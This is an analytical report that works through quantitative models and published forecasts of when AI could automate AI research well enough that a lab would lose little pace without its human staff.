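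More coders also get in each other's way and wait for each other's results, so the model takes a square root:

serial coding labour = (coding labour)^0.5

A hundred times the coders get through the work as if the original coders had become ten times faster. Coding then combines with chips to give experiment throughput, the rate at which the lab gets experiments done:

throughput = (α × (experiment compute^0.65)^−0.155 + (1 − α) × (serial coding labour)^−0.155)^(−1/0.155)

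Here α is the weight on compute. The −0.155 corresponds to the elasticity of 0.87 in the earlier table. The 0.65 is a penalty for running experiments in parallel, so ten times as many chips count as 4.5 times as many.

The last two equations bring in taste and software efficiency, S:

research effort = research taste × throughput

yearly gain in S = research effort × S^(1 − β)

METR's model has the same final equation, with β again setting how quickly ideas get harder to find. At any moment S is fixed, so research pace is proportional to research effort. If a lab loses 20% of its taste and 40% of its throughput, it keeps 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, of its pace.

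### How much coding counts

Kwa's summary doesn't give a value for α, but it reports that the modellers' 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2.0 to 201 times. With unlimited coding labour, the second term in the throughput equation disappears and only α^(−1/0.155) is left, so each speedup implies a value for the weight α.

| Pace with unlimited coding labour | Weight on coding labour (1 − α) | Rough labour exponent for headcount |
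|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 20 times (middle of the range, in ratio terms) | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 201 times | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The right-hand column shows half the weight, because of the square root. We can compare it with the labour exponent in METR's model, which runs from about 0.1 to 0.35. At the middle weight, a lab with no AI that lost nine tenths of its coders would slow by 36%, almost the same as the 37% in METR's model at an exponent of 0.2.

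The middle weight is a reconstruction, but it implies that a lab with a tenth of its experiment compute would run at 38% of its current pace, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated for AI 2027.

### What the automated coder leaves to the coders

The model's first milestone is the automated coder (AC), an AI that can match a present-day lab's coders working without AI, while running on its own and using 5% of the lab's compute. In the AI Futures Project's median case, when this milestone is reached, people and AIs together have 32 times the coding labour of people alone.

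Two equally productive workforces can do 32 times as much together as either could alone if they are good at different tasks. For example, if AI does 90% of coding tasks almost instantly but is terrible at the other 10%, the coders can all move to the hard tasks, which then get ten times as many people each. In the formula, this raises coding labour by a factor of 10^1.5, or about 32. Without the coders, the AIs could match an unaided human workforce overall by doing only about a thirtieth as much on the hard tasks as the coders could. So an AI could qualify as an automated coder while being some 30 times less productive than the staff at the tasks that hold coding back.

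Firing all the coders at that point takes coding labour from 32 back to 1. The effect on research depends on whether the 32 is a multiple of workers or of speed. AI Futures Project calls coding uplift a speedup, and it partly bases today's value on experiments that timed individual developers. But it also says the uplift comes from "aggregate coding labor", which is the quantity before the square root. Kokotajlo's December settings also suggest that the 32 refers to workers. With those settings, the speed gain reaches about 10 only in May 2030, after the automated coder has arrived, so a speed gain of 32 at the milestone would be far too high.

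On this reading, serial coding labour falls from 5.7 to 1 when the coders leave. At the middle weight, research slows by 45%.

| Weight on coding labour | 20 times the labour (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 32 times the labour | 32 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13% | 15% | 24% |
| 0.37 | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| 0.56 | 55% | 60% | 82% |

Kokotajlo's estimate is lower than the model's because the model doesn't account for AIs' ability to do coding tasks in less efficient ways than people would. This difference matters much less than the weight on coding, which nobody has measured.

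The automated coder milestone marks parity between AI and human coders, so each figure in the table is also what the lab would lose by giving up AI for coding. Human coders are marginal at that point only if coding AI hasn't sped up research much.

The loss may be smaller in practice because the definition refers to a present-day lab. By the time such an AI exists, labs will probably have more chips per coder, so the AIs alone would outproduce the coders alone. A lab that lost its coders could also give its AIs more than 5% of the compute. The next table shows how the loss falls as the AIs get more coding done on their own. It uses the middle weight and keeps the combined labour at 32, although better AIs would raise that too.

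| Coding labour of the AIs alone (coders alone = 1) | Loss if all coders leave | Loss if nine in ten leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | At most 29% |
| 2 | 37% | At most 26% |
| 3 | 32% | At most 24% |
| 5.5 | 25% | At most 20% |
| 16 | 10% | At most 9% |

The right-hand column gives upper limits because the remaining coders would take the hardest tasks, so a tenth of the coders would keep at least a tenth of what the whole group added. If only coding mattered, a lab would meet the 25% test for losing nine in ten coders almost as soon as it had an automated coder. To meet the test for losing all its coders, the lab would need AIs to supply about a sixth of the combined coding labour.

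AI 2027's milestone, a superhuman coder, is far beyond all of this. In this model's terms, its 30-fold advantages in numbers and speed multiply coding speed by 30 × √30, or 164. Achieving that by adding coders alone would take 27,000 times as many. Putting 164 into the throughput equation makes research 4.3 times as fast, close to AI 2027's multiplier of 5. The two forecasts therefore roughly agree on how much a given amount of coding speeds up research, though they attach that amount to very different milestones.

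The simple addition on each task is a weak point in the coding equations. One of the modellers says in the same comment thread that modelling how people delegate work to agents and review it would probably be more accurate, but the team didn't have such a model ready in time. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters behind the August update, thinks the main obstacle to an automated coder might be "epistemics and alignment", meaning whether people can rely on the AI's judgement and honesty. If a person has to check every piece of AI code, the automated coder will arrive later, because its definition requires the AIs to code without human help.

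### Research taste as an average

People also contribute research taste in this model. The model sets taste at 1 for the median researcher and 3.7 for the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, and assumes that taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A survey of 12 people gives this shape a little support, because in their answers a step up the scale was worth about the same percentage near the top as on average between the median and the top.

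AIs have a taste of their own, which rises with effective compute. They take over from every researcher they surpass, and the company's taste is the average of the result:

company taste = average over researchers of the larger of (their own taste, the AI's taste)

Suppose the AI's taste equals the median researcher's, which counts as 1. The AI replaces the worse half of the researchers, and the better half average 1.45, so the company's average taste is 1.23. If all the human researchers leave, the average falls to 1, a loss of 18%. Once the AI has twice the median researcher's taste, only about one researcher in twenty is still better than it, and the company's average is 2.02. Losing all the human researchers then lowers the average by 1%.

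Newer estimates of the gap between the median and top researchers hardly change these results. The loss at median taste is 20% with Lifland's revised multiplier of 4 and 21% with Halstead's 4.35.

The losses from taste and coding compound when all the research staff leave:

| AI's research taste | Taste lost | Pace lost if the AIs alone only match the coders | Pace lost if the AIs supply half the coding labour |
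|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile of researchers | 34% | 63% | 40% |
| Median | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| 75th percentile | 7% | 49% | 17% |
| Twice the median (about the 95th percentile) | 1% | 45% | 11% |
| Top researcher | About 0% | 45% | 10% |

An automated coder would probably start near the top of the table. In Kokotajlo's December settings, AIs reach median taste somewhat after the automated coder arrives, when coding is about ten times as fast. So a lab that lost everyone on the day it got an automated coder would lose somewhat more than half its pace.

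The model gives a much smaller loss in the test case, where departures are spread evenly. The company's taste is an average, so it stays the same if nine in ten people leave at random. Headcount affects pace only through coding. The lab would lose at most 29% of its pace at the AC milestone, and it would pass the 25% test once the AIs alone could do two or three times as much coding as the human coders alone.

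### Who sets the direction

The loss is this low because the model treats taste as an average, and Kwa doubts that it should. He argues that the best researchers add more than their share of the average because "they can set research directions". If the AI has median taste, the model implies that a lab of 1,000 would lose less than 1% of its taste if its three best researchers left, which few people who have worked in research would believe.

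Odder still, the average implies that a lab without AI would speed up by about 24% if it kept only the best tenth of its researchers. Its throughput would fall by 36%, but the average taste of those who stayed would be almost twice as high. If that were true, labs could gain a lot just by letting their best people choose all the experiments. Labs already do this to some extent by giving leading researchers more chips and more say, so those researchers must carry more weight than the average gives them, as Kwa suggests.

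One of the modellers replied that they had meant to replace the average but ran out of time. A more faithful version would need to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI controls, which the modeller thought would be pretty complicated. The modeller also said the model doesn't let human and AI taste complement each other. In the model, a researcher who spots a flaw that the AI keeps missing adds nothing unless they are better than the AI overall.

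At the opposite extreme, the best researcher alone would set the direction, so the company's taste would be that person's taste. If 900 people leave a lab of 1,000 at random, the best of the remaining 100 will typically have a taste of about 2.7, compared with 3.7 before. The lab loses 28% of its taste and fails the 25% test even if AI can do all the coding. At the AC milestone, with the coding loss included, it would lose about half its pace. If everybody left and the AI had median taste, the loss from taste alone would be 73%.

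Real labs lie between these extremes, since many people choose experiments but only a few choose what the lab works on. The test case is therefore likely to reduce a lab's research pace by more than 29% at the AC milestone, though perhaps by less than half.

Another commenter on the thread thinks researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that it loses value as the field moves on to new methods. If the AIs run the experiments and remember the results, the staff's taste will become outdated and their departure will do less harm every month. But if each copy of the AI starts afresh while people carry lessons from one project to the next, the lab's judgement would get worse after the staff left, even if the AI's had seemed as good as theirs at the time. Kokotajlo names the lack of this kind of continual learning as one of two limitations of current AI that seem especially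 plausible to him, although he isn't sure that AI needs to overcome it before automating research.

### How close is AI taste?

The losses also depend on how good AI research taste is when coding reaches parity, and the early evidence on this conflicts. Halstead reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. P-Zero hasn't published the evaluation, and its experts may not resemble a frontier lab's median researcher. If they do, AI reached median taste well before coding reached parity, and under the model, a lab that lost its whole staff now would lose less than a fifth of its research taste.

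*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, found a much less favorable result for AI models. It showed them pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one an experienced researcher had preferred. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the AI models, got 60%, and Opus 5 wasn't clearly better than chance. Fable 5 needed a lot of thinking time to reach 60%, and it scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

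With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% could easily be off by ten points. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and the proposal they prefer isn't always the one that would teach a lab more. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, which the researchers judging the proposals had been told not to focus on. Training might fix this fairly specific fault.

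Both results could be right, because an AI may be good at predicting which experiment will raise a score but poor at judging which problem deserves a month of work. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to write two papers, which also suggests this. If so, a single number for taste doesn't show where people are hardest to replace, and the AI's average level is a poor guide to what the lab would lose without them.

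The *TASTE* data give another reason to doubt the single scale. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and counting only judgments made with strong confidence. If experienced people disagree this much, a lab may benefit from having several of them pursue different ideas, and replacing them all with copies of one AI would lose that variety even if the AI were as good as any of them.

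### Between the two milestones

The model's next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which combines an automated coder's skill at coding with the best researcher's taste. AI Futures Project allows it only 1% of the lab's compute for research taste, less than for coding, because people currently spend less time choosing experiments than coding. But unlike AI 2027's version, it doesn't have to be 30 times faster or more numerous than the researchers.

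At that level of taste, the loss from taste is about zero under both the average rule and the best-researcher rule. A lab whose SAR only just met the coding requirement would still be 45% slower without its coders, but an SAR is unlikely to meet the requirement so narrowly, because in the model AI gets more efficient at every coding task as effective compute grows.

A lab therefore becomes able to spare its people at some point between the automated coder and the SAR, depending largely on the taste rule. On the average rule, the test case passes soon after the automated coder. Sparing the entire staff requires a more capable AI, but even that loss slows research by less than 25% by the time the AI reaches the 75th percentile in taste and supplies half the coding labour. If the best researcher sets the direction instead, even an AI that codes perfectly needs at least 2.8 times the median researcher's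 taste, which is almost four fifths of the way from the median researcher to the top one on the model's scale.

Kwa suggests that coding and taste might be two ends of one spectrum, from small tasks to large ones. Lifland made a similar argument in defence of AI 2027. If they are right, the choice between the two taste rules might shift the answer by only a few months. The evidence on AI taste so far gives more reason to expect a long gap, in which a lab could let most of its coders go but still depend heavily on a few researchers.

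## When do forecasters expect each threshold?

If AI masters coding long before it has good research taste, a forecaster should expect the automated coder some time before parity in AI research as a whole. Ryan Greenblatt has published odds for both, and his odds put the automated coder first. Most other forecasters date only one threshold, so their forecasts are less useful for estimating when a lab could do without its staff.

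### Why the automated coder comes before parity

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of parity in AI R&D by the end of 2028, with a median date of early 2031. In his definition, the lab loses everyone who can program or has done machine learning research, which would include many of its managers. He gives about a 26% chance of reaching his stricter threshold by the end of 2028, where losing these people would slow the lab by only 5%.

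*ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a summary of Greenblatt's post, lists his odds of parity as 7% by the end of 2026, 19% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028. His odds for the automated coder are 11%, 27% and 39% by the same dates. Greenblatt didn't write the summary, but its 30% figure matches his post, and a comment there from a reader who had expected the opposite order confirms that he thinks the automated coder is likelier than parity in every year.

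The definitions allow either threshold to come first. Parity is easier to reach in one respect, because going back to the AI of 2020 would hurt a lab more than giving up AI for coding alone. A lab whose AIs coded badly but chose experiments very well could reach parity first.

Greenblatt's own tests suggest that AI's strengths are the other way round. His agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. On an AI R&D task, which was to improve something already well optimised, they made about as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a bit over a week. They were bad at finding ideas and deciding which ones to spend time on. This was only one research task, and progress on it was hard, but Greenblatt also thinks that AI's taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent.

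He gives a 30% chance that AI reaches parity by the end of 2028 and a 26% chance that it reaches the 5% threshold. This implies that if AI has reached parity by then, there is about an 87% chance (26/30) that it has also reached the 5% threshold. Cotra's test is whether a lab could lose all its human staff and slow by less than 25%. It lies between the two thresholds as long as uplift is above 1.33, so his probability that AI meets it by the end of 2028 must be between 26% and 30%.

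A similar calculation from Greenblatt's numbers puts the median for the 5% threshold roughly in the second half of 2031. His odds of parity rise from 30% at the end of 2028 to 50% in early 2031, or about 9 points a year. If the odds of the 5% threshold stay four points behind, its median comes about five months after parity's. If the gap grows in proportion to the odds, it comes about ten months after. Greenblatt warns that his views aren't very stable, so this date shouldn't be taken as precise.

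### Cotra's three dates

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She expects the last step to be short because a lab at parity would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, which she thinks would speed up AI progress enormously. Redwood Research gives her median for parity as early 2030, about a year before Greenblatt's.

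Medians for successive steps can't simply be added, so we can't add a year and date supremacy to early 2031. Suppose two independent steps each take one year with 60% probability and ten years otherwise. Each has a median of one year, but both are short only 36% of the time, so the median for the two together is 11 years. Any forecast with a small chance of a very long delay has this problem to some degree.

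Greenblatt also forecasts top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median for TED-AI is around the second half of 2034, about three and a half years after his median for parity. Yet if parity arrives before 2035, he expects TED-AI to follow in only about 1.75 years, partly because he expects faster progress if parity arrives early. Cotra's median for supremacy could likewise be later than early 2031, even if she is right that the last step would probably take less than a year.

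### The automated coder in 2028 or 2030

In its April 2026 update, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to a reply under the update, most of the remaining two-year gap comes from their different views on how long a time horizon such an AI needs.

The August update says the group's timelines got slightly shorter. It presents the new medians as charts, but it also gives Kokotajlo's inputs to a simple version of the model, which is enough to work out a date. The version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

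months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift at automated coder − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo thinks that AI makes coding twice as fast today (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in May 2028. AI Futures Project says the full model gives similar results.

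The three forecasters treat the model's output differently. Kokotajlo moves it only one month earlier, because AI progress has been running at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*. That pace would bring the automated coder in mid-2027. Lifland adds time for mistakes nobody has found yet and for shortages of training data. Halstead thinks the model's chances of an automated coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, are too high. He lowers them to 60% and 80%, which puts his median before 2030.

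In August, the group also changed what it forecasts. Its dates now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Greenblatt's dates also mostly exclude aggressive policy responses, though he does account for ordinary regulatory obstacles. All of these dates will therefore seem too early to anyone who expects a serious slowdown.

### Models that turn compute into automated tasks

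METR's model gives a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI R&D tasks. Two broader models also start from effective compute.

In Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023), AI needs a certain amount of effective compute to automate each share of tasks. It automates more tasks as training runs get bigger and algorithms improve, and this speeds up research, so the next tasks are automated sooner. Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed to automate all tasks was 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms.

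Davidson gave about a 10% chance that AI would go from being able to automate 20% of AI R&D to 100% in under a year, 30% in under three years and 70% in under ten. METR's guess of 25% to 50% for January 2026 would mean that AI reached the 20% threshold by about the start of that year. Full automation would then have about a 30% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 70% chance by 2036. But Davidson's odds are several years old, and METR's guess may describe labour saved on tasks that still need people, in which case AI hasn't reached the 20% threshold yet.

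GATE, a model of the whole economy that Epoch AI released in 2025, ties the share of tasks that AI can do to the effective compute of the largest training run. Automating those tasks takes additional compute to run the AIs, and investment responds to the profits. The date of full automation depends heavily on how much compute the user assumes it takes, so GATE is more useful for comparing assumptions than for choosing a year. It gives no separate date for AI research, which could be automated long before the rest of the economy.

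### Company targets and an insider's odds

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but a company can set a goal that it has well under an even chance of reaching. The goal also doesn't specify how much OpenAI would slow without its staff. OpenAI announced that it had met its previous target, an automated research intern by September 2026, although people still often stepped in to help the agents. It could likewise meet the 2028 target and still depend on its researchers.

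In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, Greenblatt tries to make this prediction precise enough to check. He reads it as implying AI that can advance AI research without human help, at least about as fast as people would. That is close to parity, so even if the prediction came true, Anthropic might still slow a lot without its staff. Greenblatt gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027 and said the prediction would be clearly false if AI couldn't advance research in this way by July 2027.

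In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. If powerful AI would be able to do AI research alone, as Greenblatt assumes, Clark can't have thought powerful AI more than 30% likely by early 2027. He had confirmed Anthropic's prediction in September 2025, but he seems to have since become less confident than the company's official position.

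His threshold is lower than Cotra's or Greenblatt's, though his forecast sounds more radical. He asks whether a frontier model could train its own successor, with no limit on how long it takes. He says relatively uncreative AIs could probably still advance themselves, but more slowly. His threshold is therefore adequacy, and his 60% probability by the end of 2028 is consistent with Cotra's "next couple years".

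Clark's evidence also supports adequacy better than parity. When agents fine-tuned small models to raise their benchmark scores, the best results were 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human researchers' versions. On a task to speed up the training of a small language model, Anthropic's models achieved a 2.9-fold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A person needs 4 to 8 hours to get a fourfold speedup. These are impressive results on engineering problems with a score, but Clark admits it isn't clear how much of the rest of research AI can automate.

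### Why an expert panel says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong track records ("superforecasters"), got far later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of this by 2050.

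The definition accounts for some of this. AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI that could replace a lab's whole research staff but was a mediocre lawyer or school principal wouldn't count. AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own research first, and they have the data and test environments to do it. The panel's question also resolves only when most panellists agree, which could be a while after the AI exists.

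The panel's date for AGI, 2050, is 19 years later than Greenblatt's median for parity. The panel's broader definition probably doesn't explain most of that gap. TED-AI covers a similar range of work to the panel's AGI and sets a higher standard, yet Greenblatt's median for it is only about three and a half years later than his median for parity. Somebody who expects slower progress would also expect a longer wait between the two thresholds, so the definition could explain more than three and a half years of the gap, but the main reason is probably that the panel expects AI to improve much more slowly than Greenblatt does.

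### The dates side by side

The table starts with the thresholds at which a lab most needs its people. "Judgement" means a forecaster's own estimate, even if it draws on a model. Where the last column mentions the test case, the scenario is that nine in ten research staff leave; otherwise, it is that everybody leaves.

| Threshold | Forecaster and date published | Median or probability | Kind | Implied removal loss |
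|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Cotra, early 2026 | Within a couple of years | Judgement | Just under 100% |
| AI can train its successor alone | Clark, May 2026 | 30% by end of 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | Judgement | Anything below 100% |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028; slightly earlier in August | Judgement | Up to 29% in the test case, or about half if the best researcher sets the direction |
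| Automated coder | Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2030; slightly earlier in August | Judgement | Same |
| Automated coder | Halstead, August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Judgement | Same |
| Automated coder | Greenblatt, April 2026 | 39% by end of 2028 | Judgement | Same |
| Parity | Cotra, early 2026 | Early 2030 | Judgement | 50% at a twofold uplift, 80% at fivefold |
| Parity | Greenblatt, April 2026 | 30% by end of 2028; median early 2031 | Judgement | Same |
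| 99% of research tasks automated | METR, 2026 | 2032 | Model | 21% to 55% in the test case |
| Losing everyone costs about 5% | Greenblatt, April 2026 | 26% by end of 2028 | Judgement | About 5% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | July 2027, if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 | Model | Far below 1% |
| Supremacy | Cotra, early 2026 | Within a year of parity | Judgement | Below zero |
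| TED-AI | Greenblatt, April 2026 | Around the second half of 2034 | Judgement | About zero |
| AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | Panel | Probably small |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, September 2026 | March 2028 | Target | Not defined |

We rate the human contribution to research pace as only "probably small" once the panel's AGI exists, because an AI better than 90% of researchers could still be worse than the few who choose a lab's direction.

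### When a lab could pass the 25% test

Cotra's and Greenblatt's dates are for when a lab could lose all its human staff. The test case is easier to pass, but a lab that has only just reached parity would probably still fail it. With a labour exponent of 0.2, the earlier formula for AIs that can do some of the remaining work gives a 34% loss of research pace at an uplift of 2 and a 37% loss at an uplift of 5. So the lab would pass after parity, but no later than when it could lose all its staff and keep 75% of its pace.

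For Cotra, that means between early 2030 and supremacy, which she expects about a year later. For Greenblatt it means 2031, with perhaps a 30% chance by the end of 2028. (The chance could be slightly higher than that if the labour exponent is very low, because a lab could then pass the test case before reaching parity.)

The automated coder milestone gives a wider range of dates, because passing depends on how long AI takes to develop good research taste after it can code well. A lab with TED-AI would certainly pass, so Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for TED-AI set the latest year. In August, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, so he should expect a lab to pass between spring 2028 and early 2029.

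Lifland's range starts around the first half of 2030, but its upper end is harder to determine. In a comment under AI Futures Project's April update, Greenblatt says his forecasts for both milestones are close to Lifland's, though he expects TED-AI somewhat later. That would put Lifland's TED-AI forecast before the second half of 2034 and leave about four years in which a lab might first pass the test.

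| Forecaster | When the test case would first cost less than 25% |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Spring 2028 to early 2029 |
| Cotra | Early 2030 to early 2031, or somewhat later |
| Greenblatt | 2031 |
| Lifland | 2030 to about 2034 |

These ranges come from medians, so each forecaster also thinks there is a substantial chance of a date outside them. The forecasts are also far from independent. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project forecasters cite one another's estimates, and Kokotajlo says he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast coding uplift is growing. The four dates between 2028 and 2034 are therefore weaker evidence than four independent forecasts would be.

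Halstead's odds suggest that a lab is more likely than not to have an automated coder by 2030, but they set no latest date for passing the test. Clark's odds are compatible with any loss short of 100%. METR's 2032 date doesn't help predict when a lab will pass either, because the share of tasks that AI has automated makes no difference to the test case in its model. The panel's 2050 date is useful only as a late limit, since AI that good at every office job would presumably have become good at AI research years earlier. If OpenAI announces an automated researcher in March 2028, people outside the company may be unable to tell whether it has passed the test.

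## How far do the dates move when the assumptions change?

Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their August 2026 dates within three months. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

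New evidence caused most of that shift, whereas earlier shifts of several years came mainly from changes to the group's model. Changing some of these models' assumptions moves the dates a lot, while changing others hardly moves them but greatly affects how much a lab needs its people.

### The shape of the time-horizon trend

The original AI Futures Model extrapolated METR's time horizons until they were long enough for an automated coder (AC). One parameter sets whether each doubling of the horizon is harder or easier than the one before. Kwa, who built METR's simpler model partly to avoid this parameter, says changing it alone could move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

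Kokotajlo tried a milder change in the December 2025 post from AI Futures Project, replacing his preferred curve with a plain exponential trend and keeping his other settings. This delayed the AC by five years, to 2034. But the AC arrived in 2030 if the horizon also doubled every four months, as it seemed to have done since labs scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). So most of the delay depends on which stretch of past data one extrapolates.

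He prefers the accelerating curve because, on the natural reading of a horizon, people are the better choice for any task longer than the AI's horizon. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so an AI on that trend would never beat people at tasks of every length. Anyone who assumes a plain exponential probably has to interpret horizons differently and then choose a different horizon for the AC, so the five years are only a rough measure of how much the curve matters.

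### Extrapolating uplift instead

In August the group made coding uplift its preferred measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They find it easier to say how much AI would speed up coding by the time an AC exists.

Kokotajlo assumes that uplift is 2 today and will be 20 at the AC, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months. With these estimates, the simple version puts the AC in May 2028, 21 months after August 2026.

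Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Change from Kokotajlo's estimates | Months to the AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in Anthropic's staff poll | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2, the higher result in METR's experiment | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
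| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |
| The AC corresponds to an uplift of 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| The AC corresponds to an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 | September 2028 |

Raising the uplift required at the AC from 20 to 32 adds only three and a half months to the wait. Today's uplift matters more because estimates of how far it exceeds 1 range from 0.04 to 3, and each halving of that excess adds one doubling time. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait by the same percentage.

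Errors in different assumptions can also add up. The AC arrives in early 2032 with an uplift of 1.2 today and a doubling time of 10 months, but in May 2027 with an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months.

The doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, so it doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo's 5 months is even more cautious. The doubling time would still be right if staff exaggerated the gain above 1 by the same factor in both surveys, but it would be too short if growing enthusiasm for AI led them to exaggerate more in the second.

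Time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave Kokotajlo roughly the same AC date, and he took some comfort from that. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three methods. The group admits it may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simple model's results before choosing his uplift estimates.

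### The delay after AI 2027

AI Futures Project's December model put the superhuman coder three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. With Lifland's median settings, the older model gave January 2027 if horizons grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The newer one gave December 2031. The group breaks down the larger difference, of about five years, as follows:

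| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | About 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this came from time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected. Most of the rest came from modelling changes.

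One of the two causes of the two-year item is that the older model didn't properly include diminishing returns. In that model, if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever. In METR's equations, with β at the middle of METR's range, the same doubling eventually makes software about 2.9 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. If efficiency grows fivefold a year, that puts the lab about eight months ahead, and the lead then stops growing.

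The other cause is that the older model assigned too much uplift to AIs between today's and the superhuman coder. Half of that excess came from the coding error that Lifland and Jurkovic reported. The other half came from the interpolation method they had deliberately chosen, which turned out to be optimistic.

*AI 2027*'s forecasters have moved their forecasts by years in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their medians for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Lifland's was 2031 in April 2025 and the start of 2035 by January 2026. The forecasts then moved earlier, and by November 2026 everyone in the group gave TED-AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028.

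### Grading AI 2027 against reality

Another way to forecast is to measure how quickly the events in *AI 2027* are happening relative to the scenario's schedule, then stretch the rest of the schedule to match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A July update raised this to 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures one includes and how one averages them.

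At 65% of the scenario's pace, its year-long leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they also expected compute and staff to grow more slowly. Slowing from 75% to 60% of the scenario's pace would move the automated coder (AC) from mid-2027 to early 2028.

The grade depends on the baseline. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run with *AI 2027*'s timing, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the forecasters originally published, which they had drawn incorrectly. Uplift in AI research was far behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of what it had been when the scenario began. Of the quantities they graded themselves on, uplift was the most informative about how much AI was speeding up research, but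 nobody had measured it well.

### What changed in November

METR then investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues interpreted this as a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, a speedup that large by November had a probability of less than 4%.

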